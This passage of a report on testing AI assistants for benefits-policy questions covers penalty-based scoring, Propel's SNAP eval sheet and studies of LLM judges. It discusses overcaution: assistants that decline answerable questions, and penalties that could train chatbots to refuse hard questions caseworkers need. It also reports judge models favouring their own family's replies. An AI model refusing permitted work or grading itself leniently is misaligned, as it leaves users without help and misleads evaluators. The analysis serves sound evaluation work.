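| Confidence threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
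|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (plain accuracy) |
| 0.50 | 1 (as in CRAG) |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 9 |

The 2025 paper mistakenly prints a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold; a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), uses 3. It also shows that a tester can create the same incentives without negative scores by giving 1 for a correct answer, the threshold t for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. If declining earns 0.75, a system should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 75%.

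Stating the penalty gives the model the scoring rule. Otherwise, a cautious model might score lower than a bold one only because it answered as if the penalty were different. Kalai and colleagues concede that people almost never say how sure they want a chatbot to be. But an agency can put a confidence threshold in the standing instructions its assistant receives with every question, and test the assistant with the same instructions.

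Developers also use the rule in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes one earlier method that trains a model with a penalty of 1 and another that trains a separate model for each penalty.

### Two systems and 100 answerable questions

Suppose a tester asks two assistants 100 questions that the documents answer. Assistant A answers all of them, 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly. Assistant B answers 74 correctly and 6 incorrectly, and declines 20.

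| Penalty for a wrong answer | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 74 |
| 0.43 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| 1 | 60 | 68 |
| 3 | 20 | 56 |
| 9 | −100 | 20 |

A scores 80 − 20L and B scores 74 − 6L, where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. The scores are equal when L is 6/14, or about 0.43. A is better if the penalty is smaller than that, and B is better if it is larger.

If B is A with a rule for declining added, the number follows from A's accuracy on the 20 questions that B declines. A gets 6 of them right and 14 wrong, so its chance of being right on them is 30%. By the formula, a threshold of 0.30 corresponds to a penalty of 0.30/0.70, which is again 0.43.

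Kalai and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they gave real models a rule for declining. They had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut the share of correct answers from 71% to 61% and the share of wrong ones from about 28% to 9%. The model does worse on accuracy alone, but with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, its score rises from 0.43 to 0.52. The score is the same with or without the rule when the penalty is a little over 0.5.

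### Adding questions the documents do not answer

All 20 of B's refusals were unneeded abstentions. A realistic test also includes questions that the documents leave open, for any of the reasons in the previous section. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some questions have no available answer, however capable the model is. Declining these is correct and should earn the full point, provided that the reply also meets the rubric's requirements for a referral. An invented answer should lose L points, like any other wrong answer.

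Suppose A declines 40% of the unanswerable questions and B declines 80%. The table shows how their scores change as unanswerable questions replace answerable ones in a test of 100.

| Unanswerable questions | A's score, no penalty | B's score, no penalty | B leads if a wrong answer costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 74 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 78 | 74.3 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 76 | 74.6 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 72 | 75.2 | 0 |

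With 14 or more unanswerable questions, B wins even without a penalty. A developer could therefore make either system look better by changing only the mix of questions.

The mix of answerable and unanswerable questions also determines how well a useless assistant does. One that declines everything gets 20 points if 20 of the 100 questions are unanswerable and 50 if 50 are. With a penalty of 3, B gets 48.8 on the first test and 38 on the second, so it scores lower than the useless assistant on the second.

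A tester who wants one overall score should mix questions the documents answer with questions they don't in the same proportion as people really ask them. If the assistant is already in use, the tester can estimate that proportion by reading a sample of its logs. Before launch, it's safer to report scores for the two groups separately, so that readers can apply their own mix.

### A penalty estimated from the trial

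Kalai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the penalty would ideally reflect the harm a wrong answer does. They considered this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. An agency that tests one assistant for one programme knows its application and its users, so it may be able to estimate the harm roughly.

We can calculate a penalty from Gosciak and colleagues' results, though they did not propose one. We treat the caseworkers who saw no suggestion as if their chatbot had declined to answer, and use their accuracy as the baseline. The benefit of a right answer is how far it raises caseworkers' accuracy above that baseline, and the harm of a wrong answer is how far it lowers their accuracy below it. Dividing the harm by the benefit gives a penalty in the same units as L.

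| Questions | Loss from a wrong suggestion | Gain from a right suggestion | Penalty | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 19.5 points | 34.9 points | 0.56 | 36% |
| Easy | 45.3 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 81% |
| Medium | 31.7 | 25.2 | 1.3 | 56% |
| Hard | 9.2 | 45.3 | 0.2 | 17% |

On easy questions, a chatbot should decline to answer unless its answer is at least 81% likely to be right, because the caseworker would probably be right without it. On hard questions, it should answer even with a 20% chance of being right, because a wrong answer would do the caseworker little harm. Declining only the questions that seem difficult would be the opposite of what helps these caseworkers most.

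With the overall penalty of 0.56, system B scores slightly higher than system A, 70.6 to 68.8. But the trial was small, and chance differences between caseworkers alone mean the penalty could plausibly be from about 0.35 to 0.77. The break-even value of 0.43 is within that range, so we can't tell from the trial which system is better.

The figures for easy and hard questions are even less certain. Only four questions were easy. Gosciak and colleagues sorted the questions by how well the caseworkers without suggestions had done, so some probably counted as easy because those few people happened to do well on them. This exaggerates the loss from a wrong suggestion and understates the gain from a right one. The bias is reversed on hard questions, so the true penalties are probably closer together than 4.4 and 0.2.

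No suggestion in the trial declined to answer, so nobody knows how the caseworkers would have responded to "I don't know, ask the county office". The researchers also asked participants not to use Google or other tools. Nearly half of the caseworkers search Google more than once a day in their normal work, so many would look up a question that the chatbot had declined. Suppose this raised their accuracy without a suggestion from 38% to 55%, and their accuracy with right and wrong suggestions stayed the same. A wrong suggestion would then lower accuracy by 36.5 points and a right one would raise it by 17.9, for a penalty of 2.0 instead of 0.56.

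More seriously, the trial measured the accuracy of caseworkers' answers, not harm to clients, so a mistake about a small deduction counts the same as one that leads an eligible family not to apply. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility.

For the same reason, the calculation would be misleading for an assistant that serves the public directly. For people who know less than caseworkers, a right answer improves accuracy more and a wrong one reduces it less, so the formula would give a lower penalty, even though no caseworker is there to catch a mistake before they act on it. A tester could start from the trial's figure and raise the penalty for questions where a mistake could make someone lose their benefits.

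### Do penalties reward too much caution?

A system that declines everything scores 0 on answerable questions, and if the penalty for wrong answers is large enough, 0 can beat the scores of strong models. In a 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the penalty for a wrong answer. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but all four still had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so declining all 4,326 questions would have scored higher.

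That program would be worthless to a caseworker. Correct suggestions raised accuracy on hard questions from 22% to 68%, and a chatbot that declines those questions provides none of that gain. Developers who train or select models by a score that penalises errors heavily may end up with such a chatbot, especially since a strict instruction to decline is often the quickest way to reduce errors. Peng and colleagues' assistant lost most of its correct answers when given an instruction like that.

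Faulty reference answers make the problem worse. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have a defect, such as a second correct answer. If a reference is wrong, a system that gives the right answer loses the point it should have earned and also takes the penalty, while a system that declines loses nothing. With 3% of references wrong, system A would have two or three of its 80 correct answers marked wrong. It would lose about 2 points under plain accuracy, 10 with a penalty of 3 and 24 with a penalty of 9.

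The rule does not favour unneeded abstention, though, because a well-calibrated system that is more than t confident lowers its expected score by declining. The four models had negative scores because they answered many questions on which their chance of being right was below the stated threshold. A well-calibrated model would have a positive expected score at any penalty, as long as it was confident enough in some of its answers.

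The objection is therefore strongest against penalties that are too high for the purpose. With a penalty of 9, one wrong answer cancels out nine right ones, which may suit questions about deportation but not about office opening hours. The acceptable number of refusals depends on the service's purpose, and testers should be able to explain why a mistake is harmful enough to justify the penalty they pick.

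Reporting unneeded abstentions separately also helps. System B's score of 68 at a penalty of 1 does not show that it refused a fifth of the questions it should have answered. An agency could limit such refusals to, for example, 10% of answerable questions, then choose the system with the fewest wrong answers among those that meet the limit. *CalibraRL* (2026) describes a training method for document-based assistants that discourages both unnecessary abstentions and wrong answers.

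A reply to a policy question can also fall between answering and declining, which neither SimpleQA's grades nor the stated-penalty rule covers. In the trial's question about travel to a medical appointment, a chatbot that did not know the client's age or disability status could guess yes or no, decline, or reply, "Clients who are 60 or over or disabled can deduct the cost; others can't." That conditional answer is correct for every client in the example, and a rubric that accepts it lets the system avoid the penalty without withholding the rule.

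## Propel's hand-written tests on food benefits

The Los Angeles trial relied on federal error records and auditors from two states. A test of SNAP advice can also start with one person who knows the rules. Dave Guarino wrote such a test in early 2025 at Propel, a company whose app more than five million people use each month to check their food-benefit balance. He explained his method in Propel's three-article series, *Building a SNAP LLM eval* ("eval" is short for evaluation). He also published a sheet of 25 questions with the answers he expected.

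### Trying the models before writing tests

Guarino began by asking many models many questions and noting which replies were good, mediocre or bad. He found that this produced a useful set of tests faster than starting with code. Some questions had one right answer, such as the income limit for a household of two. Others had answers that depended on the state, or concerned practical problems such as a deposit that had not arrived.

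Guarino returned most often to the asset limit, the most a household can have in savings and still qualify for SNAP. Federal policy sets a figure, so a model can correctly answer "What is the SNAP asset limit?" by quoting it. But states can choose not to apply the limit, and by his count only 13 still did, apart from rare cases elsewhere. Someone with $10,000 in the bank who hears only the federal figure may not apply, even though they could qualify in most states. He therefore decided that a good reply had to explain that most applicants face no limit.

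### Three kinds of automatic check

Guarino ran his tests with Promptfoo, an open-source program that reads questions and expected answers from an ordinary spreadsheet. He chose it partly so that experts who are not programmers could write tests. The published sheet uses three kinds of check.

| Kind of check | Questions | Example | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required string | 5 | What is the most a single person can get? | A reply containing "292" |
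| Forced choice | 15 | I have no income and $10,000 in the bank. Can I be eligible? | "NO" in Texas, "YES" in California |
| Sentence for a judge model | 3 | Why is my first deposit lower than the amount I was approved for? | A reply that mentions prorated benefits |
| None | 2 | I am undocumented and have two children. Can we get food stamps? | The cell is empty |

Required strings are easy to check for and work well for names and web addresses. Four of the five strings test whether the reply sends the person to the right place, such as BenefitsCal, California's benefits website. CitizenQuery-UK gave no credit for such referrals.

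A reply can contain the required string and still mislead. "You will get $292 a month" passes, although $292 was the maximum and people with earnings often get less. In another test, a Californian who missed an interview call asks whom to phone, and the reply must contain "county". "Call the state, not your county" would pass, but "Call your County Social Services office" would fail because the check is case-sensitive. Guarino foresaw mistakes of this kind when he considered checking replies about asset limits for the word "eliminated".

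For the savings question, the model must answer only YES, NO or REFUSE. Every applicant in Texas faces an asset limit, while the vast majority in California do not. Propel reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the Texas version but the older Gemini 2.0 Flash passed. OpenAI's models all refused or got the California version wrong, and Anthropic's and Google's all passed it. A model that always answers YES would pass one version by luck, so a tester could give credit only for getting both right.

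The forced choice leaves out most of what the person needs. Texas sets its limit at $5,000, so a useful reply would tell the Texan to apply once their savings fall below that, which may be soon for someone with no income. The Californian needs to know where to apply and that the "yes" depends on meeting the other rules.

The expected answer to another question, whether undocumented immigrants can get SNAP, is NO. An undocumented parent who heard only that answer might never apply for children who are US citizens and can get SNAP. Guarino wrote a separate question about a family with an undocumented parent, but it is one of the two with no automatic check. Neither YES nor NO would be right, because the parent does not qualify and the question leaves out whether the children are citizens.

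Multiple-choice questions can allow for missing facts. One question asks when a SNAP recipient who has just been hired must report the new income, and the best option is "It depends". Two of OpenAI's smaller models chose "Immediately", and both Claude models chose to wait for the first paycheck. The "It depends" option lets a model indicate that a fact is missing without naming it. Guarino then added that the person lived in California and that their income reporting threshold, the income above which they must tell the agency, was "N/A". With these details, the person could wait until their next regular report or renewal, and only OpenAI's o1 got this right.

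When a model fails a multiple-choice question, Guarino often removes the options and reads the longer reply to find out why. He recommends this for failures in particular, so a model that chose the right letter for the wrong reason could go unnoticed.

The third kind of check gives a judge model a one-sentence criterion. For example, a reply passes if it mentions that SNAP usually prorates the first month's benefit, paying only for the days since the person applied. But "Your benefit was prorated, and you will get the rest next month" also passes, even though the second half is false. The test also needs a list of what would make a reply wrong.

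The other two sentences have similar gaps. One question asks for "ALL my options" after a denial, but the judge only looks for the option to appeal. The other comes from someone whose letter claims they owe about $3,000, and the judge only checks that a sixth-grader could read the reply, so "Ignore the letter" would pass. Guarino found that the judge's verdicts on reading level matched his own, but a judge that applies a sentence perfectly can still pass bad advice if the sentence covers too little.

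### Reference answers need expiry dates

The $292 figure was correct only through September 2025, because the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) adjusts the amounts every October. The maximum for one person in the 48 contiguous states and Washington, DC rose to $298 in USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Maximum Allotments*. It has been $306 since 1 October 2026, according to USDA's *SNAP* (2026). Anyone who ran the original sheet today would fail a model that answered $306 and pass one that answered $292.

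The question also leaves out where the person lives. The current maximum is $496 in Hawaii, down from $506 the year before, and between $392 and $608 in Alaska.

Guarino found in February 2025 that most of the models he tested gave the previous year's income limits. His own first article also used outdated figures. It gave the federal asset limits as $2,750, or $4,250 for households with an elderly or disabled member, but USDA (2024) had already announced an increase to $3,000 and $4,500 for the year that began in October 2024. Since even an expert writing about accuracy can make this mistake, anyone writing a reference answer should copy each figure from a dated source and record the date.

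The sheet has columns for the capability being tested, the question and the expected answer, but none for a source or an expiry date. Adding these would take little work for the amounts that USDA updates each year. USDA published the current amounts on 21 August 2026, nearly six weeks before they took effect.

Other answers have no fixed expiry date. California's "YES" depends on the policy option that lets states relax the asset limit. On 10 November 2026 the Trump administration proposed to narrow that option sharply, according to *Trump Administration Rule Would Take SNAP Away From Millions More Working Families*, a statement by CBPP, a research organisation that opposes the change. It was still a proposal on 2 December, when Kim (2026), in *A proposed rule to cut 6 million people off SNAP*, traced the debate behind it. The answer to the sheet's question about buying a rotisserie chicken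 is NO because SNAP excludes hot food. In June, Pope (2026), in *Hot rotisserie chicken soon could be among the foods eligible*, reported that members of Congress wanted to allow the purchase.

| Question | Answer | What could change it | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for one person, 48 states and DC | $306 | The yearly adjustment | August 2027, for use from 1 October |
| $10,000 in savings, California | Yes | The rule proposed in November 2026 | Whenever the proposal moves forward |
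| Hot rotisserie chicken | No, as of June 2026 | A change in the law | Whenever Congress acts |

Software can help with the last two. Propel had been monitoring state agencies' websites for changes, and it used that monitoring to send people official news during a government shutdown (Guarino, *Getting official state updates to 370,000 SNAP recipients during the shutdown*). A tester could do the same kind of monitoring to find reference answers that need rechecking.

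### When a refusal is acceptable

Guarino had two purposes for his tests, and they call for treating refusals differently. The first was to compare general models such as those behind ChatGPT, where Propel might tolerate a refusal if a wrong answer could do serious harm. The second was to improve Propel's own assistant for SNAP clients. There he would penalize a refusal much more heavily, because the client may then spend an hour on hold with the agency. Under the scoring from the previous section, a refusal would earn more credit in the general comparison than in the product test.

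Guarino points out that an overly literal model could also decline every eligibility question, either because the person has left out some facts or because federal rules let only agency staff decide who is eligible. He avoids part of this problem by asking whether the person "can" be eligible, which an assistant can answer by explaining what the rules allow, without predicting what an official will decide.

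The published sheet does not reflect his tolerance of refusals, even though he used it to compare general models. REFUSE is an option in nine questions but is never the accepted answer. When o1 refused the Texas question, it lost as much credit as a model that wrongly answered YES. Counting refusals separately from wrong answers, as SimpleQA does, would serve readers with either purpose.

Some wrong answers also do more harm than others. Guarino's example of harmful information is telling an eligible person that they are ineligible. A false YES in Texas may waste an application, but a false NO in California may leave someone without food benefits for months, so a product team has good reason to penalize the false NO more heavily.

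### Separating facts from opinions about good advice

Guarino prefers to compare general models on objective questions on which experts agree. He keeps more opinionated tests for the product, since good advice depends on whom it serves. A state agency has to consider all its clients, while a legal aid lawyer advocates for one, so they might answer the same question differently. A tool for agency staff would need different tests from one for applicants who speak little English.

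The asset limit question combines fact and opinion. Anyone can check whether most states have dropped the limit. Requiring a reply to mention this is a judgment about what helps a claimant, and Guarino acknowledges that his definition of correctness is stricter than the literal question requires. I think he is right here, because the federal figure alone would mislead most of the people who ask, though another expert could accept all the same facts and set a different standard.

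The sheet puts both kinds of criterion in one column and adds them into one score, so a model can lose a point for getting a benefit amount wrong or for using the word "correspondence". Reporting the two kinds separately would be clearer, with an official source for each fact and the name of the expert behind each opinion.

### What 25 questions can show

Guarino tested seven models, and newer ones have since replaced them all. GPT-4o Mini passed 48% of the questions, o3 Mini 56%, two versions of Claude Sonnet 68% each, o1 76%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro 80% each. Each of the 25 questions is worth four percentage points, so the Gemini models each passed only three more questions than the Claude models. A score of 80% on this test has a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 93%.

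He expected the scores to shift as he added questions but the ranking to stay similar. His own results cast doubt on the ranking's stability. On an earlier set of factual questions, which he called unrepresentative, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed about 73% and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 45%. On the 25 questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 80% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 68%.

The answer key also has a pattern, with C as the right answer to all four multiple-choice questions. A program that always answered C, YES or COUNTY, depending on the options, would pass 10 of the 25 questions, two fewer than GPT-4o Mini. Nobody would choose exactly those answers without seeing the key, but shuffling the options would remove the problem.

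The test is easy to repeat. The programmer Simon Willison ran it on his own computer, for at most $3.28 in model fees by his estimate. *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino's SNAP evals* (Willison, 2025) reports 78 passes, 47 failures and 50 errors, which the program summarised as a pass rate of 44.57%. The errors occurred because he had stored his access key for Google's models under the wrong name. Without them, the rate is 78 out of 125, or 62%, so someone who saw only the 44.57% would have thought the models much worse. The two runs nearly agree, since Guarino's scores for the five non-Google models add up to 79 out of 125.

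A set this small is good for finding faults and checking fixes. A developer can learn what to fix from one wrong answer about Texas, then rerun the test after changing the instructions or documents to see whether the fix worked. But the set is too small to establish how often an assistant is right about SNAP. Guarino calls it a starting point, and larger projects such as Public Benefits Bench use many more expert criteria. Even an assistant that got 99 out of 100 questions right could have a true error rate of about 5%, though Guarino imagines that such a score might justify relying on it for most policy questions.

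In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino later reported large improvements after putting an asset-limit question to about 45 models. The result is useful because people really ask this question, but it covers only one question. Propel had also published the question with a description of a good answer, partly to help developers improve their models, so some of the newer models may have learned from it.

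### Results from Propel's users

Propel has also tried tools with people who had lost their benefits. About 200,000 of its five million monthly users don't receive an expected deposit, most often because of a paperwork problem. Many then reapply, which starts a new 30-day wait, even though sending in a late form might have been enough. In California, for example, people can submit a required six-monthly report up to a month late and still get their benefits back.

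Guarino's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* describes two trials from 2025. In the first, about 1,300 Californians used a web form that asked what had happened and suggested the most likely remedy. AI wrote the form's code, but people edited the form before launch. In the second, about 1,000 people across the country used a chat assistant that combined a language model with a detailed help guide. If the assistant could not help, it passed the case to a staff member, who contacted the person directly.

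Fifty-three percent of the people offered the chat assistant used it. Propel tested both tools against randomly chosen control groups and found "modest but meaningful improvements" in how soon people received their next deposit and how many regained benefits within the month. It did not publish the size of either improvement. Few users rated the chat negatively, but most did not rate it.

These results are closer to what matters to a claimant than a score on 25 questions. But they do not show how often the chat assistant's replies were correct. Propel reported no accuracy rate, and the help guide and staff may have produced much of the benefit. A wrong reply could also go unnoticed if the person later got the right answer from the agency.

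The trials also turned up situations that the published questions don't cover. One user in Hawaii wrote "smrf", short for the state's Six Month Report Form, and the assistant understood. Another switched to Haitian Creole partway through, and the assistant followed. All these people came to the tools because of a missed deposit. The sheet has no question about that, although Guarino had tried one when first exploring the models.

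## Experiments on models that grade free text against a reference

One of Guarino's automatic checks could pass bad advice because the judge model had only a one-sentence criterion to apply. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reference answer matters by having the same judges grade the same replies with a good one, a wrong one, or none.

Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers for the study. Each pair took about an hour to write and check. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a popular test whose reference answers GPT-4 had written. They corrected 15 of those 40 references, which had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

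Six models answered the 200 questions. Three people graded each of the 1,200 replies and failed any reply that contained an error. The researchers dropped the 14% of replies on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then served as judges. The table shows how well they agreed with the human graders on questions that GPT-4o could answer, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

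| Reference given to the judge | Agreement with human graders |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, confirmed correct by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

Each figure has a margin of error of 0.06 to 0.08, so the difference between the first two may be due to chance. A wrong reference was clearly worse than none, because the judges tended to follow it and fail correct replies.

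A good reference helped most when the judge could not answer the question itself. On questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, its agreement with the human graders was 0.16 without a reference and 0.81 with a human-written one. When its own answer was the reference, agreement was 0.13. Newer models could answer more of these questions and would need less help. But no model can learn from its training what an employer's private handbook contains, or how a rule changed last month, so models that judge policy answers will often be unable to answer the questions themselves.

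Effort should therefore go into improving the reference before improving the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could grade more reliably with human-written references than GPT-4o could without them. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a study by the company Hosho, found a similar effect when judges were given source documents. The judges had to spot claims that a source did not support, and guessing would score 0.5. The weakest judge with the source scored 0.775, compared with 0.587 for the best judge without it.

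Krumdick and colleagues conclude that people can check model-written references instead of writing their own. Their results don't show how much work this saves, because the people who confirmed GPT-4o's answers could see the human-written references. A checker who has only the model's draft may miss more errors. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a 2024 experiment in which people who saw a system's verdict first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. It is safer for the checker to work out the answer from the source before reading the draft.

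Even a correct reference can mislead a judge when many answers are acceptable. On news summaries, Kumar and colleagues found that showing the judge a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision gained from showing it the article. A reference helped on questions with a single answer. Policy answers fall in between, since "12 weeks" is the only right number but a good reply can explain it in many ways. Giving the judge a list of required facts and optional extras keeps it from treating one wording as the only good one.

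### PubHealthBench: the same questions with and without options

Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy LLMs?*, tested models on guidance from the UK Health Security Agency, where they work. They used Llama 3.3 70B to write multiple-choice questions from passages in the guidance, each with one correct answer and six wrong ones. After automatic filtering, PubHealthBench had 8,090 questions from 687 documents.

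Experts reviewed 800 of the questions and estimated that 5.5% of the full set was faulty, with a 95% range of 4.1% to 7.3%. Most faulty questions had a second option that was as good as the official answer. A perfect model would still pick the official answer on those questions about half the time, so Harris and colleagues put the highest achievable score at about 97%.

The experts found it hard to decide which questions were faulty. When two of them reviewed 150 questions from an early version, they agreed on 81%, with a kappa of only 0.39. In the final review, a single person checked 650 of the 800 questions, so the 5.5% partly reflects individual reviewers' judgments of what counted as faulty.

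For the free-text version, the models answered 760 of the reviewed questions without answer options. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, received the correct answer, the source passage and five related passages. A reply passed only if it matched the correct answer, included every key detail and added nothing that wasn't in the passages.

| Model | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 91% | 74% |
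| GPT-4.5 | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 40% |
| Phi-4 4B | 81% | 18% |

Across all 24 models, the drop ranged from 17 points for o1 to 63 for Phi-4 4B. GPT-4.5 had the highest multiple-choice score but scored 15 points lower than o1 in free text, so a multiple-choice test is a poor way to choose an assistant that will write its own answers.

Some of the drop comes from real mistakes. For example, o1 recommended four weeks of extra monitoring after a scabies outbreak in a care home, while the guidance requires 12. But some of it may come from the grading rule, because a reply could fail for adding a true detail from guidance outside the six passages. The 97% ceiling also doesn't apply to free text, because when a question has two good answers, the judge may fail a reply that gives the unofficial one.

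Harris and colleagues tested the judge on 10,517 artificial replies, made by inserting known right and wrong options into templates, and it graded more than 99% correctly. Real replies are harder to grade because they leave some things out and add others. When four judge models graded the real replies, they scored 0.64 on Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two graders. Testers should therefore check a judge's reliability on real replies, including some that are only half right.

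### Short references and long replies

The question about small firms that economists put to the UK government's impact-assessment assistant shows how a long reply can miss much of a short reference. Their reference lists six things that an assessment should include:

- details of the sector
- the number of businesses in scope
- their market share
- the impact on them
- exemptions or other ways to reduce the impact
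- figures, where small firms would be affected very differently

On a generous reading, the chatbot's bullet points cover the last three and omit the first three. They also add points that the reference lacks, such as how much exempting small firms would undermine the policy's aim.

myndrws suspected length when the automatic grader failed acceptable replies, but here it is only part of the problem. If somebody cut the reply down to the three matching points, its precision would rise but its recall would still be 3/6. Looking at the two numbers separately shows whether a reply scored badly for being long or for leaving something out.

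The reference may also be too narrow, since the chatbot took its list from official guidance. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that see only a reference give low scores to correct answers that it omits. Averaging several judges doesn't fix this, because they all make the same error. A person has to read the failed replies and add any missing points to the reference. The automatic grading cost only about £2 for a full run.

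Judges that compare two replies often make the opposite mistake and favour the longer one. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges picked the longer of two summaries about 74% of the time, although the winner was on average only 13 or 14 words longer. The longer summaries may have been better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality by padding some replies with filler and cutting others short. Three of its five judges preferred the padded replies, with bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44, where 0 means no preference. Claude scored −0.12, a slight preference for replies without filler.

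### Judges that favour their own model family

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judge models favour their own replies. They used criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas", so they knew the right verdict in every case. Some judges were over 50% more likely to pass a reply that failed a criterion if they had written it.

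The researchers also examined HealthBench, a test of medical advice with more than 48,000 criteria. GPT-5 scored itself between 4 and 5 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five judges did, after adjusting for its general strictness. The smallest Gemma model gave itself nearly 11 extra points. Llama models showed no strong preference for their own family, as *Play Favorites* (2025) had also found.

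The bias was stronger for criteria about emergency referrals and for negative criteria, which describe what a reply must not contain. This matters for policy rubrics like the one for parental leave, which includes a criterion for the referral and a list of statements that make a reply wrong.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding which model wrote a reply removed only about 8% of the bias. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. A simpler precaution is to use a judge from a developer whose models are not in the test. OpenAI models got the five best free-text scores on PubHealthBench, where the judge was also from OpenAI. Harris and colleagues regraded the replies with judge models from Meta, Google and Microsoft, and the 0.64 agreement comes from comparing all four judges.

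### Judges that overrule the reference

A judge may also disregard a reference that conflicts with what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges by replacing the correct references to short factual questions with wrong ones. In one example, the correct reference was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, and the wrong one was someone who was not a footballer. The judges were supposed to grade against whatever reference they received, so a reply that gave the wrong name should have passed.

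With randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell by 27 to 49 percentage points, depending on the question set. With more plausible replacements, it fell by 8 to 22 points. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 3 points. Larger models were not consistently better, but training in step-by-step reasoning seemed to help. On one question set, a Qwen model with this training lost 7 points, while the ordinary version lost 29.

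Changing the instructions only partly helped GPT-4o. On the same set, a firmer instruction to follow the reference cut its loss from 37 points to 23. On science questions, asking it to reason before grading increased the loss from 49 points to 66.

When a rule has recently changed, a judge model that learned the old rule can overrule a correct reference. Lee and colleagues found less overruling on facts that change quickly, possibly because models learn those facts less firmly. The yearly SNAP maximum may therefore cause fewer errors than a change to a long-standing rule, such as Britain's former one-year service condition for parental leave. A tester can check for this by giving the judge the new reference and having it grade two replies, one stating the old rule and one stating the new.

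Judges seem to overrule references less often when the references are correct. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a manual check of 30 verdicts that found one error, in which the judge ignored the reference and accepted a reply to a more obvious reading of an ambiguous question. Overruling can also produce the right grade, as when Krumdick and colleagues saw judges identify a reference as wrong and pass a correct reply. But the score alone does not show when this has happened. Testers could instruct the judge to grade by the reference and separately flag any reference that seems wrong, so that a person can check it.

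### Misgraded abstentions and partial answers

A judge can easily mistake an unneeded abstention for sensible caution. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, someone asked an assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that its passages did not contain enough information to answer. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it detected that one of them included a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A reference answer with the price range should also expose the error.

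Another way to detect abstentions is to search for fixed phrases. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) compares its main judge with a second judge and with a program that looks for phrases such as "I don't know" or "not sure" in an answer's first sentence. The program suits short trivia answers but would misread many policy replies. For example, it would miss the abstention in "The handbook does not say whether parental leave is paid" and wrongly count "If you are not sure of your start date, check your contract" as one.

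Judge models and people disagree more about partial answers. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) compared a person's grades with those of judge models on 330 replies, each graded correct, incomplete or incorrect. The best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave the same grade as the person on 68.7% of them. Treating correct and incomplete as a single grade raised agreement to 83.9%, so about half of the disagreements were over whether a reply was complete.

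Judges can be too strict about incomplete answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested GPT-4o on legal questions with official answers. The judge disagreed with people on 11.7% of GPT-4o's replies, nearly always by failing a reply that people had accepted, sometimes because the reply was correct but not specific enough. The judge passed 62.1% of the replies, while people passed 72.0%.

Model judges can also be too lenient. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), judges gave partly wrong maths solutions too many marks when the approach looked plausible. In two of the published examples, the judge did this even though it had identified the student's main error.

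Human examiners sometimes disagree on the right mark too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that reached the right conclusion without naming the decisive section of the law. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8, while three judge models gave it between 5.5 and 6. The models' close agreement does not make their marks right. A reference writer can prevent much of this disagreement by stating which omissions should fail a reply.

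### What would a perfect system score?

Suppose 5% of a test's references are wrong and the judge misgrades 10% of the remaining questions. Both figures are realistic. The first is close to the share of faulty questions in PubHealthBench, and *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports judge error rates of 8% on short answers and 6% on long ones.

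A perfect system gives the right answer every time. On the 5% of questions with wrong references, its answers don't match and the judge fails them. On the other 95%, the judge passes nine replies out of ten:

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

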